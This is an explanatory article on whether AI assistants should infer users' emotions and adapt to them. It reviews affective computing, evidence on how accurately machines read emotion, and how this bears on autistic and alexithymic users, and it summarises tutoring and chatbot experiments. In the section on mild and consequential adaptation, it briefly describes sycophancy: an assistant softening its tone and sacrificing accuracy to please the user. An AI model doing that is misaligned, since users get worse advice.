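# Should AI assistants infer and adapt to users' emotional states, and for whom?

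## What does it mean for an assistant to infer and adapt to emotion?

Affective computing is the study and building of systems that detect, interpret, respond to or simulate emotion. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini now do some of this in everyday use. An emotion inference is an assistant's guess about how a person feels as they type or talk, based on their words, voice, face, recent behaviour or body signals such as pulse. Adaptation is whatever the assistant does differently because of that guess, such as using a gentler tone, offering other content, slowing down or sometimes taking an action outside the conversation.

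An assistant that infers emotion may spare a distressed user the work of explaining how they feel, but it may also respond to a feeling the user doesn't have. Some users are more likely to be misread than others because people show emotion differently. Much of the debate concerns autistic people, whose expressions and phrasing others often misread.

### From affective computing to voice assistants

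Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, a technical report from the MIT Media Lab in the mid-1990s, named the field and defined it broadly as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion. Neurological studies had indicated that emotion plays an essential part in human thought and perception. Picard reasoned that computers able to recognise and express emotion would assist people better, and might make better decisions.

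People wanted to measure emotion before then. In *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE*, Picard (2010) recalled reading about the inventor Manfred Clynes, whose "sentograph" recorded slight changes in the pressure of a finger on an immovable button. The presses showed characteristic patterns for joy, sadness and anger. Picard's students turned to wearable sensors instead. *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, a doctoral thesis she supervised (Healey, 2000), described systems that recognise affective patterns in signals from the body.

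*Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) argues for emotional communication where a machine ought to adapt to its user and needs to know when, how and how much to do so. It allows that other computers serve perfectly well as rigid tools.

General-purpose assistants have since become one of those situations. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The original ChatGPT Voice chained together three models, which turned speech into text, wrote a reply, and turned the reply back into speech. Information could be lost between the stages, since a transcript doesn't usually record that a voice was flat or shaky. Later models process the sound itself. GPT‑Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice since July 2026, listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait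 or interrupt. Google has been more explicit about emotion. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Wu and Ding, 2026) describes a voice model that registers pitch and pace better than its predecessor and better adjusts its replies when users express frustration or confusion.

### One message in four steps

Suppose a user has asked an assistant three times to fix a spreadsheet formula. The assistant explains yet again how such formulas work, and the user answers, "Fine. Just fix it."

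The system first captures a signal. In a typed chat, the signal is the message's four words and two full stops, plus the conversation so far. If the user speaks, it also includes pitch, pace and loudness, and a smartwatch could add the user's pulse.

The assistant then guesses the user's emotional state. Irritation is the obvious guess, but the user may be tired, resigned, or in no particular mood. Taken literally, "Fine" expresses agreement and "Just fix it" asks for a repair without an explanation. Some systems record the guess as a label, which other software can store and use. A language model may produce no label. It has learned from large amounts of human text which replies tend to follow curt messages, and it produces the guess and the reply in a single calculation. This makes the inference hard to inspect, because there is no record of it to look up.

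The third step is to choose a response. The assistant might repair the formula without comment, apologise first, ask whether something is wrong, or hand the conversation to a human agent. Repairing the formula is right whatever the user feels, because the user asked for it, and an assistant that took the request literally would do it without inferring any emotion. The apology depends on the guess that the user is annoyed. If that guess is wrong, the apology is unnecessary and may confuse the user.

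Finally, the assistant may or may not tell the user what it has inferred. A user who is told "You sound frustrated" can reply that they are not. They don't get that chance when the assistant changes its tone silently, and they cannot easily tell whether it softened because of a guess about how they feel.

Developers can easily build an assistant that adapts to users' emotions without telling them. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* explains how to switch on "affective dialog", which makes Gemini adapt its response style to the speaker's expression and tone. This takes one line of code, and the developer decides whether to mention it to the user. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* adds that only an older Gemini 2.5 voice model requires the setting. The setting does not apply to Gemini 3.8 Live, which Ouyang and Jaganathan announced in September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live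 and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (2026), and the page does not specify whether that model responds to tone without it. At China's 2026 World AI Conference, the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) described devices and agents that judge a person's emotion and quietly change how they speak, in *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026).

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

What a person feels, what they show and what an observer takes them to feel are three different things. Picard, in *Affective Computing: Challenges*, illustrated the difference with Spock from *Star Trek*. Leonard Nimoy, who played him, wrote that Spock had emotions but was very good at suppressing their expression. Viewers tend to assume that he had none.

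The spreadsheet user may be the reverse case, someone who feels little but writes a curt message in which the assistant perceives anger. No system has direct access to the feeling. It has to work from expression or from an ambiguous body signal such as pulse, which also rises when someone climbs stairs. We need evidence to know how often machines guess correctly, but the distinction between feeling, expression and perception complicates the question, because a guess can match what observers would perceive and still miss what the person feels.

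The gap matters especially for neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from the majority's. Autism involves differences in social communication and interaction, as well as restricted or repetitive patterns of behaviour or interests. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) involves lasting difficulty in regulating attention, often with restlessness or impulsive action. Many people are autistic and also have ADHD. The term "neurotype" means a broad cognitive style, such as autistic or non-autistic, and is meant to avoid treating any one style as normal.

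Many autistic people mask, meaning they hide or suppress autistic traits to fit social expectations, for instance by rehearsing a cheerful tone or forcing eye contact. An assistant that reads a masking user's voice accurately detects the emotion the user is displaying, which may not be the one they feel. When autistic people don't mask, observers may mistake a level voice for coldness or a literal sentence for rudeness. The sociologist Damian Milton argues that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he calls the double empathy problem.

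Many autistic adults prefer identity-first language ("autistic people") to person-first language ("people with autism") because they regard autism as part of who they are, and find that the person-first form makes it sound like an illness they have picked up. That is a good reason to write "autistic people" by default. Others prefer the person-first form, and writers should follow an individual's preference when referring to that person.

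### Alexithymia

Masking means hiding a feeling one is aware of, but some people do not know what they feel, or do not know clearly. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, including telling an emotion from a bodily sensation. It is separate from autism, though the two often occur together.

*Investigating alexithymia in autism* (Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia, 2019) reviewed 15 studies that used a questionnaire called the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. It found that 49.93% of autistic participants scored above the cut-off, compared with 4.89% of non-autistic participants, but only nine of the studies, with 230 autistic participants in total, reported how many people did so. The meta-analysis in *Emotional self-awareness in autism* covered 18 studies and found that 204 of 497 autistic people (41.0%) scored at or above the cut-off, compared with 4.9% of non-autistic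 people. The best current estimate is therefore that between two in five and one in two autistic people are alexithymic by this measure, and the larger sample supports the lower figure.

The figure varies with the sample. *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations* reports a range of 33.3% to 63.0% across single studies, and *Alexithymia in Adult Autism Clinic Service-Users* gives 55.7% to 66.2% for autistic adults at specialist clinics. The questionnaire may also be unreliable, because it asks people to report on feelings they may have trouble identifying. Researchers writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, warned that autistic and non-autistic people may interpret its items differently, so part of the gap in scores could come from the wording.

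A user with alexithymia, who cannot easily answer "How do you feel?", might welcome an assistant's suggestion but would have trouble correcting a wrong one. Kinnaird and colleagues also discuss research in which bodily arousal does not match awareness of that arousal. In such cases, a watch might register a racing heart in someone who reports no distress, and neither the reading nor the report would clearly show what the person feels.

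### UbiMyTherapist

*Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026), from the University of Ottawa, describes an ambitious design for a mental health assistant called UbiMyTherapist. It is built around a "digital twin", a profile of the user that the software keeps updating. Separate models estimate emotion from body signals, from the tone, pitch and rhythm of speech, and from typed text. The system can combine their estimates, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and it stores the results as an emotional history. When the user writes, the software retrieves relevant parts of that history, along with medical background and passages from psychology texts, and a language model uses them to tailor its reply. The assistant can also act without being asked. If signals from a wearable device suggest distress, it might speak a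 short breathing exercise to someone who is driving, or propose a longer session at home.

Al Ghoul tested a much smaller version. The 24 participants typed to four systems based on GPT‑4o. Each participant played the same fictional character throughout: a student before exams, a person grieving for a friend, or a person with borderline personality disorder. They rated the full prototype 4.58 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.04 for a version that could consult a therapy textbook but had no personal or emotional history, and 1.63 for plain GPT‑4o.

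These ratings provide little evidence about emotion inference. A volunteer's pulse cannot show what a fictional character feels, so Al Ghoul wrote simulated emotional records to match the scripts, and the trial did not test the sensing part of the design. The full prototype also added a personal history and an emotional history together, so their effects cannot be separated. Sixteen of the 24 participants used it last, after the three weaker systems. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* nevertheless describes the complete design, including real-time sensing, in the present tense. The trial supports only the narrower conclusion that people playing a role liked replies that drew on a fitting account of the character's situation and recent mood.

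### Mild and consequential adaptation

A shorter reply to "Fine. Just fix it." is a mild adaptation. If the assistant misread the user's mood, the user loses a sentence or two of explanation and can ask for it. Other adaptations are harder to undo. An assistant might give different advice because it judges the user too upset for the full answer, or it might alert another person.

ChatGPT can already alert someone else when a user may be at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small, trained team then aims to review the case within an hour. If the team shares the concern,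 the contact receives a brief notice that gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

This system infers danger more than emotion, but it uses the same kind of evidence to judge whether someone means what they seem to say. Users sign up beforehand and are told about the possible alert, and a human checks the system's guess. These safeguards are normally absent when an assistant changes its tone. The arrangement differs for teenagers, whose linked parents may receive alerts.

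It is not always clear from the wording whether an adaptation is mild or consequential. A softer tone does little harm when the subject is a spreadsheet, but when a user asks whether a business plan is sound, it can become sycophancy, where the assistant sacrifices accuracy to please the user and gives worse advice.

### Reading the user and reading other people

Some tools infer other people's emotions for the user, unlike the assistants discussed so far, which infer the user's own. Smart glasses, for example, might film the person opposite and display "happy" or "angry" to the wearer. Developers have designed many of these tools for autistic people, believing that they need help with other people's expressions.

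Both kinds of tool infer emotion, but the glasses interpret other people for an autistic wearer, while the assistant interprets the autistic user. The wearer receives the label, can compare it with everything else in the room, and may ignore it. The assistant works from the user's face, voice or phrasing, and usually applies any resulting label to its reply without showing it to the user. The person whose consent is in question also changes, from the stranger in front of the camera to the user.

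Most trials with autistic participants have tested the first kind, and they typically measure whether the user becomes better at recognising expressions or dealing with other people. A good result in such a trial would not show that the same user benefits from an assistant that infers anger from four typed words.

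## How well can a machine tell what someone feels?

Machines now predict fairly well which emotion an observer would see in a face, a voice or a message, but they are much worse at predicting what the person would report feeling. Most published scores measure agreement with observers.

### How emotion labels are made

An emotion classifier is a program that takes in a signal, such as a voice recording, and returns a label ("sad") or a position on a scale. Developers train it on a large collection of labeled recordings, repeatedly adjusting the program to bring its output closer to the labels. They then score it by how closely its output matches the labels on recordings they held back from training.

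If the recordings come from actors, the label may simply be the emotion they were told to express, such as "angry". For natural speech, developers usually ask observers to listen and choose a label. Third parties labelled the MSP-Podcast collection, for example, which holds 151,654 segments of podcast conversation from 2,172 speakers. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) points out that large collections typically have no labels from the speakers themselves.

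Suppose a woman is recorded saying "I'll be home by six" in a flat voice. Seven of ten raters choose "sad", two choose "bored" and one chooses "calm", so the developers label the recording "sad". The woman reports that she was calm, but a classifier scores a point only if it agrees with the raters and answers "sad".

The classifier learns P(label | signal), the probability that a rater would choose a given label on hearing this signal. For "sad" that is about 0.7, so a classifier that returns 0.7 has done what its developers trained it to do. But the user cares about P(felt state | signal), the probability that a person who sounds like this is sad. If we could ask a hundred people who had spoken in just this way, and twenty said they were sad, that probability would be 0.2. Hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of the 0.7 but would not bring it closer to 0.2.

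General-purpose language models mostly learn without emotion labels, but anyone testing them needs labelled examples and must decide whose judgment counts as correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* whether researchers are modelling the emotion a writer expressed or a third party's perception of it.

### Ekman, Barrett and the face

In the 1960s the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began to test Darwin's idea that all humans share the same emotional expressions. They concluded that six emotions have universal facial expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* summarises later research, including a comparison of 27 countries, that again found significant agreement about which face goes with which emotion.

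Researchers in this tradition hold that each emotion has a typical facial expression, such as furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips for anger. They accept that people's faces often differ from these expressions, but attribute the differences to deliberate suppression, social rules about what to show, or cultural "dialects".

But agreement between countries is evidence about how people interpret expressions. Even if people everywhere call a photograph of a scowling face "angry", we still don't know how often angry people scowl.

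*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on both questions. Its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, says the review covered more than 1,000 published findings. The evidence on the faces people make when they feel something came from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across single emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expected expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they do something else most of the time.

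The 22% is the probability of the face given the emotion. A camera-based system needs the probability of the emotion given the face, which also depends on how common the emotion is and how often people make the same face for other reasons, such as concentration or confusion. If people scowl in 22% of their angry moments and 5% of all other moments, and are angry a tenth of the time, then 1,000 moments would include 22 angry scowls and 45 other scowls. A system that called every scowl "angry" would be right about one time in three. The 5% and the tenth are invented for this example. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report how often the expected face appears without the emotion, so there is little data to replace the 5%.

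The evidence on perception is also less uniform than it once seemed. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little sign of universal emotion perception. It suggests that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors were moderately consistent only when portraying fear, happiness and surprise. This is a problem for any classifier that learns from acted faces, because actors told to "look angry" do not produce one recognisable pattern.

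Barrett and colleagues also warn that what researchers call "accuracy" is agreement between people, because no objective test can confirm that someone is angry. Researchers rely instead on the participant's report, an observer's judgement, or their own assumption that a certain film clip makes people angry.

### Do context and combined signals solve the problem?

Those who think emotion inference can work reply, with good reason, that people in daily life don't judge feelings from the face alone. We also consider what has just happened, how the person sounds and how they usually behave. A scowl after a lost argument means something different from a scowl over a crossword, and a system with access to the same facts should guess better than one that sees only the face.

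Appraisal theory offers one explanation of why this should help. It holds that elements of an expression reflect how a person evaluates an event, for example as unexpected or unpleasant, and that observers first infer these evaluations and then work out the emotion. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues tested the theory in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (2019). In the study of actors, raters judged the same photographs differently once they had read the scenario, which also supports the importance of context.

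For this reason, engineers have built systems that combine signals. *Emotion recognition and human-robot interaction* (Seijo Barquin, Castano and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and lists many systems that scored above 95% on standard databases. Systems that combined several kinds of input scored between 78.9% and 99.75%, while the best face-only system scored 99.10%. Because the systems used different databases, we can't tell from these scores how much combining inputs helps. The scores also measure agreement with whatever labels each database contains. Seijo Barquin and colleagues found hardly any demonstrations of a rehabilitation robot that recognises a patient's emotion and adjusts its assistance in response.

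Context can improve a classifier's estimate of what someone feels, but only if its developers have some record of what people felt to train it on. If all the labels come from observers who watch the video, hear the voice and know the story, the classifier gets better at predicting the judgments of well-informed observers.

### What face, voice, body and text can reveal

Researchers often rate emotions on two scales instead of naming them. Arousal runs from calm to excited, and valence from negative to positive. Anger and fear are both high in arousal and negative in valence, so a system that gets both scales right may still be unable to tell anger from fear.

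| Signal | What it can reveal | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | A hint of a named emotion, usually better than chance | Scowls of concentration, deliberate smiles, poor light or camera angle |
| Voice | Arousal as listeners hear it | Agitation or calm that the speaker's voice doesn't carry |
| Body signals | A change in bodily arousal | Exercise, and the fact that many emotions produce the same change |
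| Text | Valence, and a named emotion when the writer names it | Sarcasm, missing context, feelings the writer leaves out |

Software that infers emotion from faces must first detect facial movements, and it can get those wrong. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs that detect these movements agree with expert human coders more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions. In a 2017 contest that used everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. These programs have probably improved since, but even perfect detection of facial movements wouldn't establish what the person felt.

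Body signals such as pulse can be measured without an observer's judgment, but they don't reliably show which emotion someone feels. Barrett and colleagues report that in anger the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same. It also rises in other emotions. Single experiments often find a bodily pattern that separates one emotion from another, but the pattern changes from one experiment to the next, even with the same methods and similar groups of people. Brain-scan studies have been inconsistent in the same way. A watch can therefore detect a change in someone's body, but an assistant needs other evidence to infer what the person feels.

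El-Tawil and colleagues compared voice and text directly and tested the gap between observers' and speakers' ratings. They trained one model on the sound of the podcast segments and two on the transcripts, all using observers' labels. They then tested the models on other collections, including 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own arousal and valence right afterwards. They scored the models with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

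| Monologues: what the model had to predict | Voice model | Text models |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, as observers rated it | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Arousal, as speakers rated it | 0.03 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Valence, as observers rated it | 0.42 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Valence, as speakers rated it | 0.26 | 0.31–0.32 |

The models could predict arousal from the voice and valence from the words when they were scored against observers' ratings. Against the speakers' own ratings, performance collapsed for arousal and fell by more than a third for valence. The models' errors explain only part of this drop. The observers' arousal ratings did not agree with the speakers' either, so a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would still have failed to predict the speakers' arousal ratings.

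Results were better on a second collection, of acted conversations, where the voice model reached 0.53 for the speakers' own ratings of arousal. But those speakers had rated themselves after watching their recordings, which made them partly observers. El-Tawil and colleagues think this probably explains why the speakers' ratings were closer to the observers'.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Language models' strongest results are on written tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, and each scored far above the 56% average of the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

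A typical question concerns Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor leaves the company. The test-taker must choose whether he most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the obvious choice, but Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check that answer against a real person's feelings. Two of the five tests ask what a character feels, and their answer keys come from theories about which situations and cues go with which emotion, backed in one case by empirical research. The other three ask how best to handle one's own or someone else's emotion. Experts set the key for one of these, and the keys for the other two come from theories of emotion regulation and conflict management.

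On the two tests of what a character feels, the models scored 78% and 85%, compared with 60% and 67% for the human samples. That is a clear lead, though smaller than the headline figure. It shows that the models can identify what people in a described situation usually feel, which is useful when a user has explained their situation to an assistant. But Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that the clear-cut vignettes leave out much of the ambiguity of real conversation, and that tests from Australia and Switzerland may not suit other cultures.

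Language models score lower when a character hides a feeling. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 items, written with experts in both Chinese and English. On the tasks with fixed answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 57% in English and GPT‑5 averaged 54%. On English items about hidden emotions, no model exceeded 38.33%. GPT‑5 scored 57.60% on the Chinese versions of those items and 31.94% on the English ones, so changing the language can greatly alter a model's score on the same scene.

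One test item shows how much a model's score depends on the answer key. A senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models label the junior's emotion as grievance, but the experts' answer is aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues see a consistent error here, with models mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt. They may be right, but a real junior colleague might have felt both, or just wanted suggestions.

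### When the person supplies the answer

Some recent tests compare guesses about people's emotions with what those people reported themselves. Li and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 authors, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six annotators, three of whom shared the author's age group, gender and race, then labelled each post. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also labelled the posts.

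The researchers scored the models and annotators with F1, which combines precision, the share of their labels that the author had also chosen, and recall, the share of the author's labels that they found. A perfect score is 1. The models together reached 0.40, the demographically similar annotators 0.32 and the other annotators 0.28. The models' advantage over the similar annotators came from recall. The models found half of the authors' labels and the similar annotators found 29%, while both had a precision of 0.38.

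Everyone did well when an author wrote "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts with few emotional words. For example, one author chose love, excitement and optimism as the labels for a post that introduced a pet dove. Reddit replies shown without the rest of the conversation were also hard. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional to everyone else.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of an assistant. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 typed conversations with language models on topics such as money, friends and hobbies. During the conversations, they could mark shifts in their mood by choosing from 20 words such as "nervous" and "jittery", and they reviewed these marks afterwards. Eleven models, including GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then predicted the marks turn by turn.

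The models' F1 scores for exact matches lay between 0.11 and 0.14. Exact matching is harsh, since a model that predicts "jittery" for a user who chose "nervous" gets no credit. With partial credit for similar emotions, the scores rose to between 0.23 and 0.28. The models performed worst with users whose mood worsened during the conversation, who may be the users a developer most wants an assistant to notice.

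Both studies also tested whether background information helps. Li and colleagues told the models each author's age, gender and race, which barely improved the results. Lubrano and colleagues gave the models the user's starting mood and psychological profile, and most models did no better overall. These results suggest that giving an assistant more data about its user may achieve little. They don't refute the argument from context, because a questionnaire is a poor substitute for knowing someone.

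Self-reports have weaknesses too, and not only in people with alexithymia. Anyone may tick boxes carelessly, and Li and colleagues kept some doubtful-looking labels because nobody could check them. They also asked people what each of their posts expressed, which may not be everything they felt. In Lubrano and colleagues' study, marking a mood was optional, so a model could be marked wrong for detecting a feeling that the user hadn't recorded. Some of the models' apparent errors must come from noise in the answers. Still, a person's own report is usually the best evidence available, and an assistant needs a strong reason to override it.

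### What an average user can expect

On this evidence, an assistant can probably read an average user's feelings from typed messages about as well as a stranger would, and perhaps better, but strangers are poor at this. The assistant will usually recognise a feeling that the user states or strongly implies, and it can often tell whether a feeling is good or bad. It is much less reliable at identifying the particular emotion. Hearing the user's voice helps it judge how agitated they sound, but that may have little to do with how agitated they are.

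Guesses appear to be most accurate when the subject matters to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate each passage's personal significance from 1 to 5. In the monologues, the same model's predictions of self-reported valence reached 0.8 for the most significant passages and 0.49 for the next level down, and fell to nearly zero for the least significant. The result is promising but provisional, because a model rated the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand. If it holds, an assistant will judge feelings more reliably when a user talks about a divorce than when they ask for help fixing a spreadsheet formula.

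These conclusions apply mainly to English speakers, and the conversation tests that used self-reports involved only a few people. Models released after spring 2026 may score higher. A system that is accurate on average can still misread some people, perhaps including autistic users, far more often than others. How accurate an assistant needs to be depends on how much a wrong guess would harm the user.

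## Do users gain when an assistant responds to their emotions?

Users tend to like an assistant that responds to their emotions, and they often trust it more. There is much less evidence that they learn more, solve more problems or feel better in the long run. Even when an assistant reads a user's mood correctly, responding to it can make the answer worse.

The evidence is hard to interpret because studies often mix three kinds of behavior. Some assistants are warm to everyone, whatever the user's mood. Some have emotional conversations because users start them, for example by describing a divorce. Others infer that a user is confused or upset and adapt their responses. Only experiments on this adaptation directly test whether inferring emotions helps.

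A good experiment compares two versions of one system that differ only in whether they respond to the inferred emotion, but even this comparison can mislead. Suppose a tutoring program encourages students whenever it detects boredom, and its students learn more than students who get no encouragement. Encouragement might help bored and interested students equally, in which case the boredom detector contributed nothing. To rule this out, researchers need a third group that receives the same amount of encouragement at random moments.

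### Tutors that detect boredom and confusion

Some of the first experiments on responding to users' emotions used tutoring software. In *I Feel Your Pain*, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the main ones in the mid-2010s, including their own work on AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics through conversation. A later version, Affective AutoTutor, also checks the student's replies, posture and face for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. If it detects mild boredom, it might say that the material can be dull and offer to help the student through it. For confusion, it might attribute the difficulty to the material and encourage the student to keep going. Its animated face and synthetic voice express matching emotions.

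D'Mello and his team randomly assigned 84 students to two half-hour sessions with either the affective tutor or the original. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the affective tutor, but only in the second session. Students who already knew a lot learned less from it in the first session. Students who used the affective tutor did better on transfer tests, which ask them to apply what they have learned to new problems. The team still concludes that the affective strategies improved learning only for students with little prior knowledge.

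The experiment doesn't show that these students gained because the tutor detected their emotions. The affective tutor also offered sympathy and had an expressive face and voice, which might have helped beginners even without emotion detection.

Forbes-Riley and Litman included the missing control group in a study that the review describes. Their spoken physics tutor, UNC-ITSPOKE, monitored students' voices and words for uncertainty. When a student gave a correct answer but sounded unsure, the tutor added an explanation or a follow-up question. Of the 72 students, some received this extra teaching when they sounded unsure, some at random moments, and some not at all. The first group learned slightly more than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The detector often missed uncertainty, so a better one might have produced a clearer benefit.

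Burleson and Picard also used a careful control in a study of 61 children solving a puzzle. Some children saw an animated companion that copied their expressions and posture after a four-second delay, and its skin reddened when sensors indicated physiological arousal. Others saw a companion whose movements followed a recording based on earlier participants. The researchers found no significant differences in perseverance, frustration, motivation or attachment to the companion. With about 15 children in each of four groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

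In other studies, too, either only some students learned more, or students preferred the program without learning more from it. The tutoring program GazeTutor used an eye tracker to detect when students looked away, then told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. Strong students learned substantially more with these interruptions, while weaker students learned somewhat less, the reverse of the AutoTutor pattern. Another program inferred students' emotions from how long they took over a problem and how many steps they used. In an experiment with 80 learners, its motivational messages didn't improve learning, but the learners preferred it to the control version.

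### Experiments with language models

Language models can adapt much more flexibly than these tutors, which mostly chose from prepared messages. The recent experiments are still small, and most measure users' impressions better than how well those users do.

In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built two IT support chatbots from GPT‑3.5. One used software to score how positive or negative each message was, and was instructed to answer in a tone that suited the score. The other was instructed to always stay stoic and focus on the problem. The 30 participants, mostly the researchers' friends and family, each acted out an invented computer problem and mood with one of the chatbots.

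Two-thirds of the participants said the chatbot had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the two versions. Negative feelings fell by about the same amount in both groups. But participants rated their trust in the emotion-sensitive chatbot at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the stoic one, and thought it more knowledgeable. Brun and colleagues recognise that people may trust such a chatbot too much, since it was no better at solving their problems. The experiment can't separate the effect of adapting to emotions from the effect of warmth, so a chatbot that was friendly to everyone might have earned the same ratings.

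*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) tested a system that adapts an answer while the text is still appearing on the screen. The system tracks the user's face through a webcam. If the face suggests confusion, the underlying model, Llama 3, can switch at the end of a sentence to simpler words or a concrete example. If it suggests boredom, the model can switch to a summary. Twenty participants used Aura, the same Llama model without adaptation, and GPT‑4o to learn the differences between commonly confused pairs of concepts, then took short quizzes.

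| Result | Aura | Llama 3 without adaptation | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated learning gain (1 is the maximum) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correct quiz answers | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| Average time with the assistant | 73 seconds | 100 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Participants who ranked it first | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The time saved is the most convincing result, because participants reached about the same quiz score in less time. The evidence on learning is weaker. The gain was measured by participants' own ratings of their understanding, and although it was larger with Aura than with plain Llama in a direct comparison, a test across all three systems found no significant difference. Participants also reported slightly less frustration and confusion with Aura, but these differences weren't significant either.

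Schuchert and Holz did not include a version that changed style at random, so we don't know how much of the 27 seconds saved relative to plain Llama came from reading people's faces. Summaries and simpler explanations might save any reader time, regardless of their expression. Nobody noticed the changes mid-answer, which suggests that Aura made them smoothly, but also that users couldn't have corrected a mistaken guess.

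Some evaluations don't measure whether users gain. *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths tutor that infers students' emotions from their text and faces. It reports improvements of 23 points in "win rate" and 3 points on another scale, but these scores rate the tutor's replies and do not show whether students learned more maths. *Sympatheia* (2026) evaluates how well a voice assistant's replies adapt to a stated emotion. In one part, ten volunteers asked neutral questions aloud while showing expressions such as anger or disgust on cue. An assistant could do well on such a test and still be of little help to someone who is really angry.

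An assistant may not need to read users' emotions accurately for them to feel understood. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional support companion called PAIR for 14 days. When a user described an event, PAIR estimated how they felt and chose a way to help. The researchers compared these estimates with users' own ratings. Across 1,093 sessions, users reported a more positive mood after the guided conversations, and anxious users reported feeling calmer. However, whether users felt understood had little to do with how accurate PAIR's estimates were. They said they felt understood when it explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings.

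Moods often improve by themselves after a bad moment, so the before-and-after ratings don't show that PAIR caused the improvement. The weak link between accuracy and feeling understood is more informative, because it suggests that a companion that asks good questions may give users much of what they value without estimating their emotions precisely. Users also complained when PAIR forgot their corrections or repeated advice, which suggests that remembering what users say may matter more than inferring feelings they haven't mentioned.

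These experiments leave open whether adaptation helps. Aura's users finished sooner, and some of AutoTutor's beginners learned more. But only two of these studies, one by Forbes-Riley and Litman and the other by Burleson and Picard, tried to separate the effect of responding to a student's state from the effect of the extra help or expressiveness itself. Neither found a significant benefit, though both are old and small.

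### Emotional conversations that users start

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which around a quarter of people reported using AI for emotional support. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts from ChatGPT's first year. Users valued a listener that was always available, didn't judge them and never seemed exhausted. Some used it to prepare for therapy or to draft difficult messages. They also worried about privacy, wrong advice and replies that agreed with everything they wrote.

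Public opinion has since become more mixed. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed posts from several social media platforms and found that average sentiment about using chatbots for mental health fell steadily from early 2025, even as discussion grew. The trend is approximate because a language model labeled the sentiment, and people who post about chatbots aren't typical of all users.

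*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that followed users for longer than most experiments. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). A personal prompt might ask the participant to reflect on what they were grateful for, and a non-personal one might concern historical events and technology.

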